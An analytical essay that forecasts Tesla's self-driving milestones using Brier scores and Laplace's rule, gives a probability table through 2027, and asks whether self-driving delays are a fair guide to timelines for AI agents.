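Optimists made most of their mistakes about self-driving cars that people could own, while pessimists made most of theirs about self-driving taxis in limited areas. A forecaster who had forecast the two separately in 2018 would have avoided most of these mistakes.

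### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask members for a probability on a precisely worded question and score the forecasts once the answer is known. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25.

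If "highly confident" and "shocked" mean about 90%, Musk's forecasts for 2021, 2022 and 2023 each get a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing about cars and applied Laplace's rule each January would have forecast 17%, 14% and 13%, for an average score of 0.02. The comparison favors the simple rule a little, because a forecaster who always says "not this year" scores well until the year it happens.

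The questions also need careful wording. In March 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, another programmer, $10,000 that Level 5 cars would be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030. But a Level 5 car by definition drives everywhere, so if robotaxis in 2030 work well in forty cities and nowhere else, the two men will have to decide whether those cars count.

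### Customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027

Tesla's date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, which by Lambert's account covers only cars that owners add to the taxi fleet, needs the same treatment. A fair test is whether at least 100 customer-owned Teslas with steering wheels are driving unsupervised inside the taxi zones by 30 June 2027. The steering wheel requirement excludes Cybercabs, which Tesla also plans to sell to private buyers. Otherwise, Tesla could claim that it had delivered once a single Cybercab was in a private garage, while owners of ordinary cars were still waiting. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, gives the Cybercab's price as $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software.

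Tesla's recent promises are a better starting point than its old ones, because they name specific events. It made five in 2025 and early 2026:

- It delivered a car that drove itself to the buyer's home, a day before the promised date.
- It began Cybercab production in the promised month.
- It missed the June 2025 date for taxis in Austin with no one in the car.
- It missed the end-of-2025 date for removing safety drivers.
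- It missed its plan for seven more cities by mid-2026.

Two out of five gives 43% by Laplace's rule, which fits these better than it fitted five dates for the same thing.

The software is a reason to go higher. It already drives Tesla's Model Y taxis, and 苏 reports that Tesla's total driverless mileage rose eightfold in the third quarter, to about 2 million miles. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of 10 million miles by December. It also reports Tesla's statement that, between 22 January and 18 October, the service caused no injuries, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists.

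That safety record covers far fewer than 10 million miles, because Tesla had driven at most about 3.3 million by mid-October. Human drivers have an airbag crash roughly once in 2.8 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe would get through 3.3 million without one about 30% of the time. A clean record over all 10 million miles would be stronger evidence, because such a fleet would manage it only about 3% of the time. Even then, a record that leaves out crashes other drivers caused is easier to keep clean than one that includes them.

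This promise's history is a reason to go lower. In July 2025 Musk said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the fleet during 2026. Tesla has less than four weeks left to do it and is not trying to, so the current date is already a postponement. Musk also sounded wary at the December shareholder meeting. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, quotes him calling the ability for the public to rescue stuck cars remotely "dangerous functionality". Musk also expected Tesla to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs itself. If Tesla finds it hard to hand over a car built for the job, it has some way to go before it can run thousands of cars that other people own, clean and insure.

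These considerations roughly offset each other, though the postponement counts for slightly more. A reasonable estimate is a 35% chance by the end of June 2027 and 65% by the end of that year.

Almost none of that probability applies to what owners paid for, a car that takes them where they want to go. The chance that any owner of an AI4 car can ride unsupervised across a whole US state is about 3% by June 2027 and 10% by the end of that year. If the software keeps improving at the pace in the volunteers' data, it would reach Waymo's level outside the zones between late 2028 and 2031, and validation would add about a year. If version 15 is as good as Tesla says, that date could come two or more years sooner. The middle of the range is about 2029. For HW3 cars without a new computer, the chance is close to zero.

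### "Everywhere on Earth" in 2027

At the same meeting, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports that he would be "shocked" if it didn't, and that he said availability would depend on regulators. He had also used the word "shocked" in January 2022. A few months before the meeting, he had been more guarded. *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* (Huang, 2026) notes his cautious tone about robotaxis when Tesla presented its second-quarter results.

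That condition makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. If no regulator in Brazil or India lets the cars drive alone, nobody can show that the cars couldn't have done it. The forecast can be tested only if it is about something people can use.

Even the supervised version is far from approved worldwide. Musk said in January 2026 that he expected approval in Europe and China by February, and in December he hoped for both that month, according to 刘. By October nine EU countries had approved it one at a time. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Finland and Italy have approved it since then. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD Europe Vote Pushed to December, Delaying Software Revenue* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its own vote from 6 October to December at the earliest. Regulators have spent most of a year on a system that needs a driver, so they will not approve a driverless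 one everywhere within the next twelve months.

| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU-wide approval of supervised FSD | 31 December 2026 | 20% |
| Tesla hands a Cybercab to a private buyer | 31 December 2026 | 50% |
| 100 customers' cars with steering wheels drive unsupervised in taxi zones | 30 June 2027 | 35% |
| The same | 31 December 2027 | 65% |
| Owners of AI4 cars can ride unsupervised across a whole US state | 31 December 2027 | 10% |
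| Tesla gives the public unsupervised rides in any country besides the United States | 31 December 2027 | 15% |
| Unsupervised driving is available in every country | 31 December 2027 | Under 0.1% |

The Cybercab row has even odds because Musk says Tesla plans to sell a small number in December, but NHTSA is still questioning the car's certification. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information and reportedly gave it until 30 October to answer.

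Some events would justify changing these numbers quickly, though another confident statement from Musk would not. If Tesla names a city, terms and a price for owners by the end of March, the 35% should rise to about 60%. If no customer's car has joined the fleet even as a trial by the end of April, it should fall to about 10%. Tesla could most easily raise the 10% for a whole state by publishing how often drivers have to take over from version 15 and by starting to run its taxis regularly on highways. If Tesla had a serious crash and handled it as badly as Cruise handled its own, every number in the table would fall.

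### Whether self-driving is a fair guide to other AI

AI forecasters disagree about what these delays imply for the rest of the field. Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a Waymo car had given him a nearly perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that the product then took another decade. He said each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last, and that Tesla got through two or three of them in his time there. Based on this experience, he expected AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to need about a decade as well.

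Brooks had described the underlying mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). When a person does something impressive, we can safely guess what else she can do, but when we make the same guess about a machine, we are often wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety concerns will keep AI's spread slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

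An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task without an error 82% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will do so 98% of the time. The two agents would look much the same in a short demonstration.

Patel raised the main objection with Karpathy in the same interview. A car has to go years without a serious mistake, but most software doesn't. A programmer can run an agent's code, see it fail and ask for another attempt, but a collision can't be undone. Karpathy answered that mistakes in some code are just as serious, since one security hole can expose millions of people's records. He is right about that code, but mistakes in a lot of other useful work are easier to fix.

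The other objection is that AI has improved quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organisation METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. The length of task that the best model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching just under an hour by the time of the paper. Models now manage far longer tasks. At an 80% success rate, the same model managed only about 15 minutes. That gap is about two doublings, so on this trend models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 14 months after they reach 50%. If the gap stays that small at higher standards, Karpathy's decade is much too long, but nobody has measured it at the roughly 99.99% reliability that a driverless car needs.

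Jain and colleagues, writing from within the industry, give a reason to doubt the comparison. They pointed out in 2021 that machine learning had transformed image recognition and the game of Go but not driving, and they blamed the planning rules that engineers still wrote by hand. If they were right, some of the delay came from a method that the language models behind today's agents never used. Tesla's experience after it gave up hand-written planning partly supports their explanation.

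Whether the comparison holds probably depends on who catches the mistakes. Tesla's supervised software, which relies on the owner to correct it, reached every North American buyer in November 2022 and now has 1.7 million paying users, according to 凤凰网科技. The first Tesla taxis without an employee aboard followed 38 months later, in one city. Forecasts for AI assistants resemble the first case, and forecasts for AI that works unchecked resemble the second.
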